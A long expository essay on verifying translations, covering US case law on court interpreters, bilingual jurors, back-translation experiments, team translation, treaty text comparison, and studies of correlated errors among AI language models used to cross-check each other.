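| Ruling | Whose words are they? | Must the prosecution offer the interpreter for questioning? |
|---|---|---|
| *Nazemian* (Ninth Circuit, 1991) | The defendant's, if the four factors support it | Not if the interpreter was a conduit |
| *Charles* (Eleventh Circuit, 2013) | The interpreter's | Yes |
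| *Ye* (Ninth Circuit, 2015) | The defendant's, on the four factors | No |
| *Taylor* (Maryland, 2016) | Those of a third-party witness | Yes |
| *AdonSoto* (Massachusetts, 2016) | Depends on the Ninth Circuit's factors | Not if the interpreter was a conduit |
| *Lopez-Ramos* (Minnesota, 2019) | The defendant's | No |

Gildea's comparison of an interpreter to a court reporter is weak because anyone in the room who knows English can tell whether the reporter typed the right word, but few may be able to judge the interpreter's choice between "illegal" and "wrong." Spineto had to choose between "very well" and "too well," explain how Italians told the time, and ask a witness what he meant. Morris complains in *The interlingual interpreter* that courts which treat interpreters as machines discourage them from asking for clarification, and so cause mistakes.

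The conduit theory has a better practical defense. A telephone interpreter may handle thousands of calls before the trial and remember nothing about the one at issue. Questioning could reveal that she had little training or didn't know the suspect's dialect, but it probably wouldn't recover his exact words. Barkett was willing to accept that there might be better ways to check an interpretation but answered, quoting the Supreme Court, that the Constitution guarantees confrontation, which addresses the legal objection but not the interpreter's lack of memory.

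Sometimes the prosecution can avoid the problem by calling the interpreter to testify. Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Romo-Chavez* (2012) summarizes a case in which a customs officer interpreted for a suspect, though he was not qualified as a court interpreter. The Ninth Circuit treated the officer as a conduit for the suspect's words and added that he had testified at the trial anyway.

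### The law since 2023

The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. It declined to hear Ye's case even though, according to her *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2016), the government had conceded that the appeals courts were divided. In December 2023, a federal judge in the Virgin Islands found the courts still divided and had no ruling from his own appeals court to follow (*United States v. Saldana-Sanchez*, 2023).

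The Ninth Circuit was still applying the four factors in July 2024 (Ninth Circuit, 2024). The defendant, Khan, spoke fluent English and had not disputed any of the interpreter's renderings during his interview. The court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Lili Tydingco*, where it found that the defendant knew enough English to correct a mistranslation. Both defendants could check their interpreters, much as the Babylonian judge Rava could check his, but Charles could not because she knew no English.

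In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), as *Sixth Amendment Leading Case* explains, the Supreme Court held that the right of confrontation applies when a substitute expert repeats an absent analyst's statements and his opinion depends on their being true. A police officer who repeats an absent interpreter's English is in a similar position, so the ruling strengthens the reasoning in *Charles*. But in *Franklin v. New York* (2025), Justice Alito suggested that *Crawford* itself might be the problem. If the Court abandoned *Crawford*, *Charles* would lose its legal basis. Alito's statement did not change the law, and a defendant's right to question the interpreter still depends on where the trial takes place.

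Even the Eleventh Circuit doesn't always require the translator to testify. In a later case, it allowed English transcripts of recorded telephone calls without the original translator's testimony. An agent who had listened to the calls and a man who had taken part in them testified that the translations were substantially accurate, and the defense could question both. Nobody could have verified the translation of Charles's conversation this way unless someone had recorded the Creole.

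### Does cross-examining the witness expose mistakes?

Cross-examination can reveal an interpreting mistake if an answer doesn't fit the question. A lawyer can ask about the same fact again in different words, or ask the witness what he meant, as Spineto did with Majocchi. But the questions usually go through the same interpreter, who may repeat the error. And if the witness seems to contradict himself, the jury may conclude he is lying.

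*Lost in Translation* (Karton, 2008) describes an interpreting mistake at Nuremberg that made defendants likely to appear to contradict themselves. German speakers often begin an answer with "ja" while they think, as English speakers begin with "well," but the interpreters had been translating it as "yes." If a prosecutor asked a defendant whether he had known about a crime, a hesitant "ja" was translated as an admission. If he then denied it, he appeared to have changed his answer. Peter Uiberall, who noticed the problem when he became chief interpreter, said that "once that 'Yes' is in the transcript, the man is stuck."

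Interpreters also change the questions. In *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* (2004), the linguist Sandra Hale reported on recordings of Spanish-speaking witnesses in local courts in New South Wales, Australia. Lawyers often began hostile questions with "well" or "now," or ended them with tags such as "didn't you?" Interpreters tended to leave these out. "You saw the car, didn't you?" might reach the witness as "Did you see the car?"

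An interpreter who softens a lawyer's question can help a truthful witness who might otherwise give in to pressure, but can also help a liar. The official record will not show the change, because the transcript contains the lawyer's aggressive English question and the English version of the reply, but not the milder Spanish question that the witness answered. Someone reading the transcript may think the witness stood up well to aggressive questioning, when he only heard the milder version.

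Susan Berk-Seligson, another linguist, spent seven months observing American courts for *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990) and recorded 114 hours of proceedings. She found that interpreters often kept the content of an answer but changed its style by adding phrases such as "sort of," filling in words the witness had left implied, or dropping a polite "sir." A lawyer who checked the interpretation only for factual errors would find nothing to object to.

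To test whether leaving out a witness's polite forms of address affects how jurors see him, Berk-Seligson played about 550 mock jurors a recording of a man testifying in Spanish through an interpreter. In one version the interpreter translated his polite forms of address, and in the other she left them out. Those who heard the polite version rated the witness as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy, although the facts in his testimony were the same.

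Hale tested hesitation in a similar way. Listeners rated a witness better when the interpreter tidied up his speech than when she kept his pauses and uncertain phrases. An interpreter can therefore make a witness more believable by being less accurate. If the witness is hesitating because he is inventing the answer, tidying hides a useful sign from the jury. If he is only nervous, the smoother version may be fairer to him, but the interpreter isn't supposed to decide which it is.

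These experiments measured first impressions of short recordings. Real jurors watch the witness, hear other evidence and discuss the case, so a missing "sir" probably has less effect on a verdict than on a rating. But the results support treating style as part of accuracy. One practice manual, *Objections at depositions of non-english speaking witnesses*, has a separate objection for an interpreter who fails to convey a witness's tone, emotions and body language.

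### Bilingual jurors

A juror who knows the witness's language can check the interpreter at no cost, but a jury is likely to include such a juror only if the language is common. If one potential juror in ten understood Spanish, a random jury of twelve would have a 72 percent chance of including at least one who did. For a language that only one person in a thousand understood, the chance would be about 1 percent.

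American courts tell jurors to rely on the official English interpretation, and lawyers may exclude jurors who might not do so. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a Brooklyn prosecutor had removed Latino jurors from a case in which the main witnesses would speak Spanish. He explained that two of them had looked away and said only that they would try to accept the interpreter's version. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the prosecutor's reason concerned the jurors' answers and behavior rather than their ethnicity. But he also saw "a harsh paradox" in disqualifying people who had learned enough English to serve because they knew another language.

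The case for a single record is that all the jurors should decide on the same evidence. If a bilingual juror privately decides that "yes" should have been "I think so," he becomes a second interpreter whom nobody has sworn in and neither side can question. He may be wrong, especially if he grew up with a different dialect, and the other jurors can't tell. An appeals court can't review a translation he offered in the jury room.

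Excluding bilingual jurors removes people who might notice a mistake in the official translation, without making that translation more accurate. In practice, it also removes many more members of some ethnic groups than of others. Bilingual jurors who stay will still understand the original testimony. A juror told to believe a translation he knows is wrong may obey, or he may quietly ignore the instruction.

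In *Hernandez*, Kennedy retold an exchange from an earlier trial. An interpreter had translated a word as "bar," and a juror, Dorothy Kim, said she thought it meant a restroom. The interpreter told her that jurors were supposed to listen to the English. Kim appeared to answer, "You're an idiot," though she later explained that she had said, "It's an idiom." Before the judge removed her from the jury, someone asked the witness, who made it clear that none of the conversations had taken place in a restroom. Because Kim had spoken up, the court could settle her doubt with one question, whereas she might otherwise have taken it into the jury room.

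Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in *Hernandez*, suggested that bilingual jurors could report doubts about the interpretation to the judge. The judge can then check a doubtful word with the witness and both sides' interpreters, and give all the jurors the same correction. This keeps a single record while using what the bilingual jurors know.

### A juror's complaint in Virginia

In a case that a federal appeals court decided in October 2025, three members of the MS-13 gang were on trial in Virginia, and a former member, Javier Bonilla, testified against them in Spanish. Juror 41 sent the judge a note saying she was fluent in Spanish and that the translation that day had been "really poor." In *United States v. Roberto Cruz Moreno*, Maddox (2025) describes the hearing that followed.

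The juror told the judge that Bonilla had sometimes answered the interpreter's question instead of the lawyer's, and had sometimes corrected the interpreter. She remembered confusion about a backpack with a gun in it and about who had stood by a fence. José Lopez, one of two interpreters assisting the defendants, called the interpreting "slightly shy of catastrophic." But two other interpreters had noticed no serious errors. One of them, who had been taking turns with the man Lopez was criticizing, said she would have reported any serious errors.

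The judge refused to declare a mistrial but offered to let the defense question Bonilla again. The defense lawyers declined, and the appeals court took this as a sign that the mistakes were minor. But a defense lawyer may also decline because he is reluctant to let a damaging witness repeat his story, especially if the clearer version might be worse.

The appeals court's reasoning was stronger when it looked at the mistakes one by one. It didn't matter exactly where the backpack had been, since Bonilla had always placed it in the back of the car. But the court also reasoned that Bonilla's corrections suggested the interpreting was accurate overall, even though he could correct only what he noticed and understood in English. Lopez explained that interpreters learn to correct a colleague only when he has reversed the meaning, so smaller mistakes could have passed without comment.

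Both the juror and Lopez struggled to give examples. Lopez recalled that Bonilla had spoken of splitting a coconut with a machete, and that the interpreter had said, "A machete was used to open a box." The judges could check only the English. According to the transcript, the interpreter had said that one could use a machete for any number of things, "maybe to open boxes," so Lopez had misremembered it. Maddox cites only Lopez's recollection for the Spanish.

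### What a recording adds

If the Spanish had been recorded, the judge could have had the disputed passages played that evening, and another interpreter could have listed the errors in the whole day's testimony. That list would have been a better guide than the examples a juror and a colleague happened to remember, which may have been neither the worst nor typical.

The prosecution in Lopez-Ramos's case never verified who the telephone interpreter was or where they were working. Federal courts, by contrast, swear in their outside interpreters on the record before a proceeding (New York State-Federal Judicial Council, 2025). But Minnesota's ruling is easier to defend because the police filmed the interview, so the defense lawyers had the original Spanish and could have hired someone to check it. As Gildea pointed out, they never formally challenged the translation. In Minnesota the defendant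 has to prove that a translation was inadequate, which would be close to impossible without a recording.

Two experts can listen to the same recording and still disagree, as Spineto and Brougham might have about "very well" and "too well." A recording can show which word a witness used and how he said it, but not always what he meant. It also has to include the interpreter's questions in the foreign language, or nobody can tell what the witness was answering. An ordinary courtroom microphone may not pick up an interpreter whispering a translation of English testimony to a defendant.

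Somebody must also listen to the recording early enough to correct the English record. The Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry's *Interpreter Law Checklists*, written for state hearings, allow the presiding officer to order a recording of both the original testimony and the interpretation, but the court reporter's record remains the official one. If the reporter has typed "yes" and the recording has "creo que sí" ("I think so"), the party who wants the record corrected has to find the passage, have someone translate it, and ask for a correction.

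## What does translating a text back into its original language reveal?

An American researcher who cannot read Danish can check a Danish version of her questionnaire through back-translation. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the Danish back into English. Someone then compares the two English versions and asks the translators about any difference in meaning.

Back-translation reveals a mistake if the mistake survives the second translation. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example from a European survey that mentioned charities and their "campaigning." The back-translation had "election campaigning," because the German translator had used the word for an election campaign. Back-translating the survey also produced a false alarm when "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a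 federation."

A back-translator can hide an error by guessing what the author meant. Suppose a repair manual says "tighten the nut," and the Spanish translator writes *nuez*, a walnut, instead of *tuerca*. The back-translator sees that the text is about an engine and writes "nut," so the two English versions match.

Mark Twain showed how easily a back-translation can make a sound translation look bad. In 1872 a French magazine published his story about a jumping frog, and Twain translated the French back into English word for word. In the original, a stranger sees nothing about the frog "that's any better'n any other frog." In Twain's retranslation he says, "I no saw not that that frog had nothing of better than each frog." The French sentence was grammatical, but Twain had copied its two-part negative, *ne ... pas*, into English. He could fairly complain that the French translator had lost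 the stranger's rural dialect, but readers could not have discovered that from his retranslation because it mangled everything.

A literal back-translator would write "tighten the walnut," which exposes the error, but would also turn good idioms into nonsense. One who writes natural English raises fewer false alarms but hides more mistakes. Researchers often prefer literal back-translation. Behr and Hanke planned to tell their back-translators not to improve anything. Bundgaard and Brøgger's 2018 study of what medical translators write about back-translation online has similar advice in its title, *«Don't fix bad translations»*.

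### Brislin's experiment on Guam

Researchers were using back-translation before anyone had tested it thoroughly. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, describes a survey in Laos, published in 1963, whose author could not find anyone able to translate English into Lao. The questions were translated from English to Thai to Lao, then back through Thai to English. Some came back so different that the author revised the English and checked all the other versions.

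For *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), the psychologist Richard Brislin recruited 94 students at the University of Guam who between them spoke ten languages besides English. Some translated 300-word English essays, and others translated the results back into English. There were six essays, an easier and a harder one on each of three subjects: art, child-rearing, and race and intelligence. Brislin also wrote a still harder set, but the students could not start translating it.

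The subject, the difficulty and the language all affected the number of errors. The essays on art had the most errors and those on race had the fewest, although Brislin had expected the essays on race to cause the most trouble because the students might feel strongly about them. He suggested that the students knew the debate about race and intelligence from their psychology course. Translations into Chamorro, the language of Guam, were better than those into Palauan. But 13 of the 20 Chamorro translators had passed two semesters of English composition, compared with four of the 20 Palauans, so the difference may have come from the translators' English.

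Brislin and a second reader each compared 90 back-translated essays with the originals and listed the errors. They largely agreed on which essays had many errors, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.93, but agreed less on what the errors were. Only 51 to 64 percent of the errors on the longer list were also on the shorter one, so a researcher who relies on one reader will probably miss some errors that are visible in the back-translation.

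Many errors in a translation do not show up in its back-translation, and some errors in a back-translation are the back-translator's own. Brislin had bilingual students compare some of the translations directly with the English. Their error counts correlated at 0.58 with the counts from the back-translations, so the back-translations accounted for only about a third of the variation. He also tested whether people could answer questions about the translations they had read. Their scores were unrelated to the number of errors in the back-translations (a correlation of −0.02), though Brislin thought the questions may have been too easy to separate good translations from bad. The bilingual students found fewer errors in one set of Palauan essays than in any other set, but its back-translation was very poor because of the back-translator's mistakes.

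Brislin gave three reasons why two matching English versions might not prove that a translation was good. First, both translators may wrongly treat the same pair of words as equivalent, such as "amigo" and "friend," and repeated back-translation will not expose this shared error. Second, a skilled back-translator may make sense of a bad translation. Third, the first translator may keep the grammar of the original, so that the text goes back into English easily but is useless to people who know only the other language.

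He therefore also judged translations by what people did with them. In one test, 30 people followed instructions for making a picture out of blue and green paper, half of them in English and half in Chamorro, Palauan or Kusaien. Palauan uses the same word for blue and green, but nobody made more than one mistake out of a possible eight.

The other test used a 33-item questionnaire that measures how much people try to make a good impression. Six translators translated it from English into Chamorro and back three times, and Brislin also changed the English when a phrase did not translate well, a method he called decentering. This took more than 200 hours. Then 80 bilingual students, in four groups, answered it in English, in Chamorro, or in alternating languages. The groups averaged between 13.95 and 14.45 "true" answers, which suggests that the two versions worked alike.

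Brislin recommended combining back-translation with other checks. A trial with ten Chamorro speakers had revealed problems that back-translation missed, and his final seven-step procedure included a trial and a critical reading by a bilingual. According to Coulthard, later researchers often say that they followed Brislin without saying which of the several procedures in his article they mean. Brislin's own 1986 chapter on the subject kept only one of his five tests, the comparison of the two English versions.

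### Repairing a helicopter from a translated manual

Brislin's next study used texts in which a translation error could cause an accident. The United States was handing over military equipment to South Vietnam, and the manuals were in English. Sinaiko and Brislin (1970), in *Experiments in Language Translation*, had twelve experienced translators put parts of aircraft manuals into Vietnamese and back into English. The researchers found an average of five to seven errors per hundred words.

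Deciding what counted as an error took judgment. Vietnamese had almost no technical terms, so translators used descriptions. "Tachometer" became "rotation measuring device," which is clumsy but correct. But "flight station," the place where a mechanic should stand, came back as "while in flight," which could have led him to do the test in the air.

The back-translators worked slightly faster than the translators, at about 450 words an hour compared with 400, because they could write "rotation measuring device" without working out what it was. Even so, translating everything back added almost 90 percent to the time spent on translation.

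Back-translation ranked translations well in Sinaiko and Brislin's *Evaluating Language Translations* (1973). The researchers chose three translations of a passage from a helicopter manual whose back-translations had different numbers of errors. They gave each translation to more than 20 Vietnamese airmen, who answered ten questions with the text in front of them. Readers of the translation with the fewest errors in its back-translation scored 6.1 on average, and readers of the other two scored 4.3 and 2.6. A Vietnamese linguist who compared the translations with the English ranked them in the same order.

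In the most demanding test, crews of three carried out a 12-step engine adjustment on a real helicopter while American sergeants recorded their mistakes. The Vietnamese crews used the English manual or one of three translations. The best translation began as separate drafts by two translators, who reviewed each other's work and agreed on a joint text, which a linguist then revised. A freelancer and a commercial translation company supplied the other two, and nobody reviewed them.

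| Crews and manual | Steps without error | Steps with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese, reviewed translation | 73.1% | 5.6% |
| Vietnamese, freelance translation | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| Vietnamese, commercial translation | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| Vietnamese, English manual | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| American, English manual | 73.2% | 0% |

With the reviewed translation, the Vietnamese crews completed as many steps without error as the Americans did. With the commercial translation, they did much worse than with the English manual, and one crew could not follow the translation at all. The company's translator had left out a sentence and written "British centimeters" for inches. A mechanic who took these for ordinary centimeters would have made every gap about 40 percent of the correct size.

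Opinions about the translations were misleading. Two bilingual readers, one an expert on helicopter maintenance, called the commercial translation "pretty good." Most of the airmen the researchers talked to after the test disliked the best translation because its terms were unfamiliar, and would have preferred the English manual they had trained with.

Sinaiko and Brislin could not use all their methods on the same texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a back-translation would have exposed the errors in the commercial version. It would probably have exposed the missing sentence, because a back-translator, like the second interpreter in a relay, cannot restore what the first one dropped. But a helpful back-translator might have changed "British centimeters" to "inches," which would have hidden the error.

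A test of this kind is too expensive for routine use. It also works only with texts that tell somebody to do something. A person who misunderstands a survey question still ticks a box, so nothing visibly goes wrong.

### Later tests of the method

Most of the later research is about questionnaires, because back-translation became standard in the health sciences. *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), by Dorothée Behr, is the most direct test of what the method detects. Behr used records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey, whose organizers had already compared back-translations with the English. When she had other people repeat the comparison, they did not flag the same problems. Brislin and his second reader had also often listed different errors.

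Behr also had native speakers check the translations directly. They found that the back-translations had revealed some real problems but also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems. One missed problem was in the statement "I have felt downhearted and depressed." The German translation used *depressiv*, which was translated back as "depressed" and looked right. But *depressiv* suggests the illness more strongly than "depressed" does, so someone who was merely sad might hesitate to agree.

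A later paper by Behr and Michael Braun, *How does back translation fare against team translation?* (2023), compared back-translation with team translation, in which several people discuss the translation itself. They started with German translations of questions from an international social survey, in which they had identified 29 mistranslations and other wording problems. None of the 29 remained in the team's final version, but 22 remained after back-translation and correction.

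The difference is large, but Behr favored team translation before she had the data. When she and Hanke presented the planned experiment in 2019, they said research was needed to help spread one method, ideally team translation. The experiment also tested only a simple form of back-translation, without the bilingual reading and the trial that Brislin recommended.

Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, separated the effect of back-translation from that of an expert committee by making four French versions of an English questionnaire for patients with chronic illnesses. According to MedPath's *Adaptation Process of Patient-Reported Outcomes, an eVALuation Study*, two translators produced a basic version. The researchers then made a second version using back-translation, a third using a committee, and a fourth using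 both.

Fifteen bilingual people compared the four versions with the English and ranked the two that had been through the committee highest. A difference that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. Epstein and colleagues concluded that the committee helped make the content accurate and that back-translation had only a moderate effect.

They also randomly assigned the four versions to 4,074 patients with arthritis, kidney failure or diabetes, and found no significant differences in how the questions worked as measurements. Behr and Braun found something similar in a web survey. Of 15 questions tested in both German versions, five produced significantly different answers, but they could clearly trace only one of those differences to an error that back-translation had left in. Many wording errors therefore seem to do little harm in a survey. An error in a drug dose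 or a treaty can matter much more, because the reader acts on that one sentence rather than on an average of thousands of answers.

Back-translation still leads to useful corrections. Poder, Guertin and colleagues translated a questionnaire about young children's health into Canadian French. They changed 13 of its 91 sentences after reviewing the back-translation, then made 14 more changes after trying the questionnaire on 13 parents.

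Translating back will almost never reveal that a correctly translated question is wrong for the country. McAllister, Burström and Corrigan (2021), in *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire*, adapted an American questionnaire about attitudes to mental illness for Swedish doctors. One question asked whether they would share a carpool with a patient every day. A Swedish translation of "carpool" would come back as "carpool," but the study's expert committee pointed out that people in Sweden don't carpool in that way and only give someone a lift occasionally, if it is convenient. The final version asked how likely the doctor would be to drive the person to work if the two of them could meet.

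McAllister and colleagues say that the committee, not the back-translation, found the problems with meaning. But they say they sent the questionnaire for back-translation only after the committee had discussed it twice and three experts had tried it out, so the back-translator had fewer errors left to find. Their experience supports using a committee, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

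### Team translation and bilingual review

Team translation starts with two translations instead of a translation and a back-translation. *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr et al., 2020) describes the European Social Survey's procedure, called TRAPD for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Two people translate the questionnaire separately, then meet with a reviewer to compare their versions and agree on one. An adjudicator settles any remaining disputes. The team also tests the result on members of the public and records the reasons for its decisions.

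If one translator writes *nuez* and the other *tuerca*, they will notice the difference and can settle it by looking at the engine. They also discuss tone and grammar, which usually disappear in a back-translation. Many languages have a formal and an informal word for "you," but both come back into English as "you." A questionnaire could address elderly patients as if they were children, and nobody reading the English would know. The firm cApStAn warns in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that a back-translation may also fail to reveal answer choices that no longer fit the question grammatically. The firm sells checks by bilingual reviewers, so it has an interest in the argument, but the claim is plausible because a back-translator who writes natural English could easily repair such a mismatch without noticing.

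The helicopter experiment gives some support to this approach, because two translators and a reviewer produced the best manual. The freelancer had the same glossaries of technical terms but no reviewer, and the crews who used his version completed far fewer steps without error. However, the experiment tested only one translation of each kind, so the difference may be partly due to who the translators were.

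A simpler alternative is to have a bilingual person compare the translation directly with the original. The European Social Survey has outside reviewers do this after a national team has finished its translation. According to Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016), the reviewers label each proposed change by type, such as an inconsistency or added information, and may mark it as "key" or "minor." The survey can require the national team to accept each change or explain why not, so translators can't quietly ignore a correction but the team can still reject a bad one.

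These methods depend on finding good bilinguals, and someone who doesn't know the language can't easily identify them. Coulthard, himself a translator, wanted to show that experts make back-translation unnecessary. In his first trial, two experienced translators produced separate Portuguese versions of a health questionnaire and then worked on a joint one. A back-translation of an early draft revealed nothing new to them and missed many problems they had already discussed. In his second trial, a translator turned out to be inexpert or unprofessional, and the result was unacceptable. Coulthard takes this as further evidence that expertise is essential, but it also shows that even a specialist can hire the wrong person.

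Two translators who learned the same wrong equivalent will agree on it, just as two interpreters would. A reviewer may also not check a fluent translation closely enough, which is perhaps why the two bilinguals approved the worst of the helicopter manuals.

### Taking part without knowing the language

Defenders of back-translation point out that it gives people who can't read the translation a version they can read. Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues (2017) draw on experience at a European cancer research organization that uses its questionnaires in many languages. In *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires*, they report a general consensus among the main groups in the field that reviewing the back-translation is an important step.

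The person who wrote a questionnaire often knows what its questions are meant to cover when its translators do not. Suppose a question about "activity" is meant to cover housework as well as sport, and the back-translation has "exercise." A bilingual reviewer might accept the word, because "activity" often does mean exercise in a health questionnaire, but the author would object. In the Swedish study, one of the original questionnaire's creators was on the research team and had to agree to every change. A back-translation lets someone in that position see what the translated questions mean.

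Coulthard objects to this because it lets people control a translation they can't read. If the author insists that every phrase come back unchanged, the translators may have to abandon good wording for a closer copy of the English. A translator who expects to be judged by the back-translation also has a reason to write stiffly, since a word-for-word version is easier to turn back into the original. The check then makes the translation worse, as Brislin warned.

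The author can avoid much of this by treating the differences as questions for the translator. If "tachometer" comes back as "rotation measuring device," the translator can explain that Vietnamese has no such word. The author can also ask about phrases that came back unchanged, for example, whether *depressiv* sounds like a diagnosis. Software can now produce the back-translation in seconds, but she still has to take the translator's word for the answers or ask a second bilingual.

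### Comparing treaty texts before signature

When two governments sign an agreement in two languages, they usually give both texts equal authority. The texts must then match in more than general meaning, because each government may later rely on the exact words of its own version. Foreign ministries therefore ask people who know both languages to compare the texts directly.

Linguists and lawyers from both sides typically go through the agreement clause by clause. They check that figures, dates and cross-references match, that each defined term has the same equivalent throughout, and that an obligation in one language has not become an option in the other. The negotiators can still change either text at this stage, so if an English phrase has no good Russian equivalent, they can reword the English, much as Brislin did with his questionnaire. In the United States, the State Department's language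 office confirms in writing that the two texts have the same meaning in all substantive respects.

If the second text isn't ready by the day of signing, the governments can sign one version and agree that the other will have equal authority once they have exchanged notes confirming that it matches. This gives the linguists more time, but the negotiators may be reluctant to reopen the signed text if the comparison reveals a problem.

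In this comparison, unlike in most checks on a translation, each side has a reason to look for errors that hurt it. If the Russian text gives Moscow an extra month to pay, the American linguists have good reason to object. But both sides may leave an ambiguity alone if each can present its own version favorably at home, as the Japanese and Americans could in 1854.

Small differences in a verb can be dangerous. In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. The Amharic text said that Emperor Menelik II could use the Italian government in his dealings with other countries. In the Italian text he consented to do so, and Italy took this as an obligation that made Ethiopia its protectorate. Someone who checked the Amharic only by back-translation might have taken "could use" and "consents to use" to mean the same thing. A linguist looking for obligations would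 have had to ask whether Menelik was still free to write to London himself. Menelik later repudiated the treaty, and the dispute led to a war that Ethiopia won at Adwa in 1896.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires governments and courts to presume that a treaty's terms have the same meaning in each text. If comparing the texts reveals a difference that the ordinary rules of interpretation can't remove, they should adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, in light of the treaty's purpose. Governments can avoid having to reconcile the texts by agreeing beforehand that one will prevail, often one in a third language that both sides' lawyers can read.

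## Is comparing AI translations or summaries an independent check?

Someone who cannot read a document can now ask several AI systems to translate or summarize it and compare the results. This takes minutes, needs no second translator, and catches errors that only one system makes. But the systems are less independent than two strangers might be, because AI companies can train them in similar ways on much of the same text. They often make the same mistakes, and the comparison misses any that all of them make.

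### One figure caught, one qualifier missed

The user gives every system the same text and instructions, in separate sessions so that no system works from another's output. The user then breaks each output into single claims, such as a date, an amount or a promise, and compares them across outputs. If two claims conflict, or a claim appears in only one output, the user checks the source.

Suppose a health official who can't read Portuguese is deciding whether to buy a vaccine for nursing homes. A Brazilian report describes a trial in which the vaccine cut hospital admissions by a third among 2,400 adults under 65. She asks three AI systems for a short English summary of the report.

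| Claim | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 2,400 | 24,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Hospital admissions | Down by a third | Down by a third | Down by a third | Down by a third |
| Age of the people | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Under 65 |

Comparing the summaries reveals the 24,000 error. She can check the figure against the Portuguese text, as long as she knows that "2.400" there means 2,400. But all three summaries leave out the age limit, so comparing them doesn't reveal the omission, and their agreement may make her more confident than a single summary would have. The wrong figure hardly affects her decision, but the missing age limit could lead her to buy a vaccine that the trial didn't test on people of nursing-home age.

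If just one summary had mentioned the age limit, she could have noticed that the other two did not. But treating every such gap as a warning produces many false alarms, because summaries are meant to leave out details and each leaves out different ones. Comparing for gaps works better with translations, which should contain everything in the source.

She could also ask each system who took part in the trial. A system that left the age limit out of a summary may well mention it when asked. But she has to think of the question, so it helps to keep a standard list of questions: whom a result covers, under what conditions it holds, and how certain the report is.

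### How often do different models give the same wrong answer?

Most current AI translators and chatbots use large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models guessing at random would pick the same one a third of the time. On average, they picked the same one 60 percent of the time. In a larger collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random guesses.

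Pairs of models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A user who picks systems from different companies therefore can't be sure that they are independent.

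Random guessing is a low baseline, because a well-written wrong option attracts people too. Knight and Leveson's programmers, working at two different universities, also made the same geometry mistakes. Agreement above chance therefore doesn't prove that shared training data caused the errors. For someone relying on the comparison, the cause matters less than whether the errors coincide.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allowed for the fact that two good models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure takes the observed rate of agreement, subtracts the rate expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the most that could be left over:

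(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on about 81.3 percent. If they actually agree on 95 percent, the score is (0.95 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.73. A score of zero would mean they agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, rather than only its final choice.

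Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. As systems improve, they make fewer errors, but comparing their outputs may miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues say that reliable methods for comparing free text are still lacking. A translator has no list of options, so two bad translations of a sentence can differ in many ways, and a reader would notice the difference. A translation system is also given the source text, while a model answering a test question may not know the fact. Shared errors may therefore be less common in translation than in these tests, but we can't tell from the tests by how much.

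### Tests in 2026

Newer models are more accurate but still make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, choose the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

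Hossain and colleagues express this loss as the number of independent judges that would supply as much statistical information. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, that number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are therefore equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. The formula does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. In this test, the majority was right 93.3 percent of the time, about one percentage point better than the average model. In a second test, with 300 cases about the safety of answers, the majority was right 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the average model. A majority can do worse than the average model because two models that share an error outvote a third that has the right answer.

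The leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40). The errors of small models that anyone can download correlated with those of the leading models at only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effectively independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so a user who investigated all their objections would waste a lot of effort on false alarms.

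Models may also fail together more often than comparisons of pairs suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. Chen would have expected about 2 percent from the correlations between pairs. With only 17 such problems, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, and it would be lower if some official answers were wrong.

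A vote cannot produce a right answer that none of the models gave, so Chen treats this rate as a limit on what combining models can achieve. It limits comparison less strictly, because if ten models give ten different wrong answers, a vote fails but a reader can still see that something is wrong and go back to the source.

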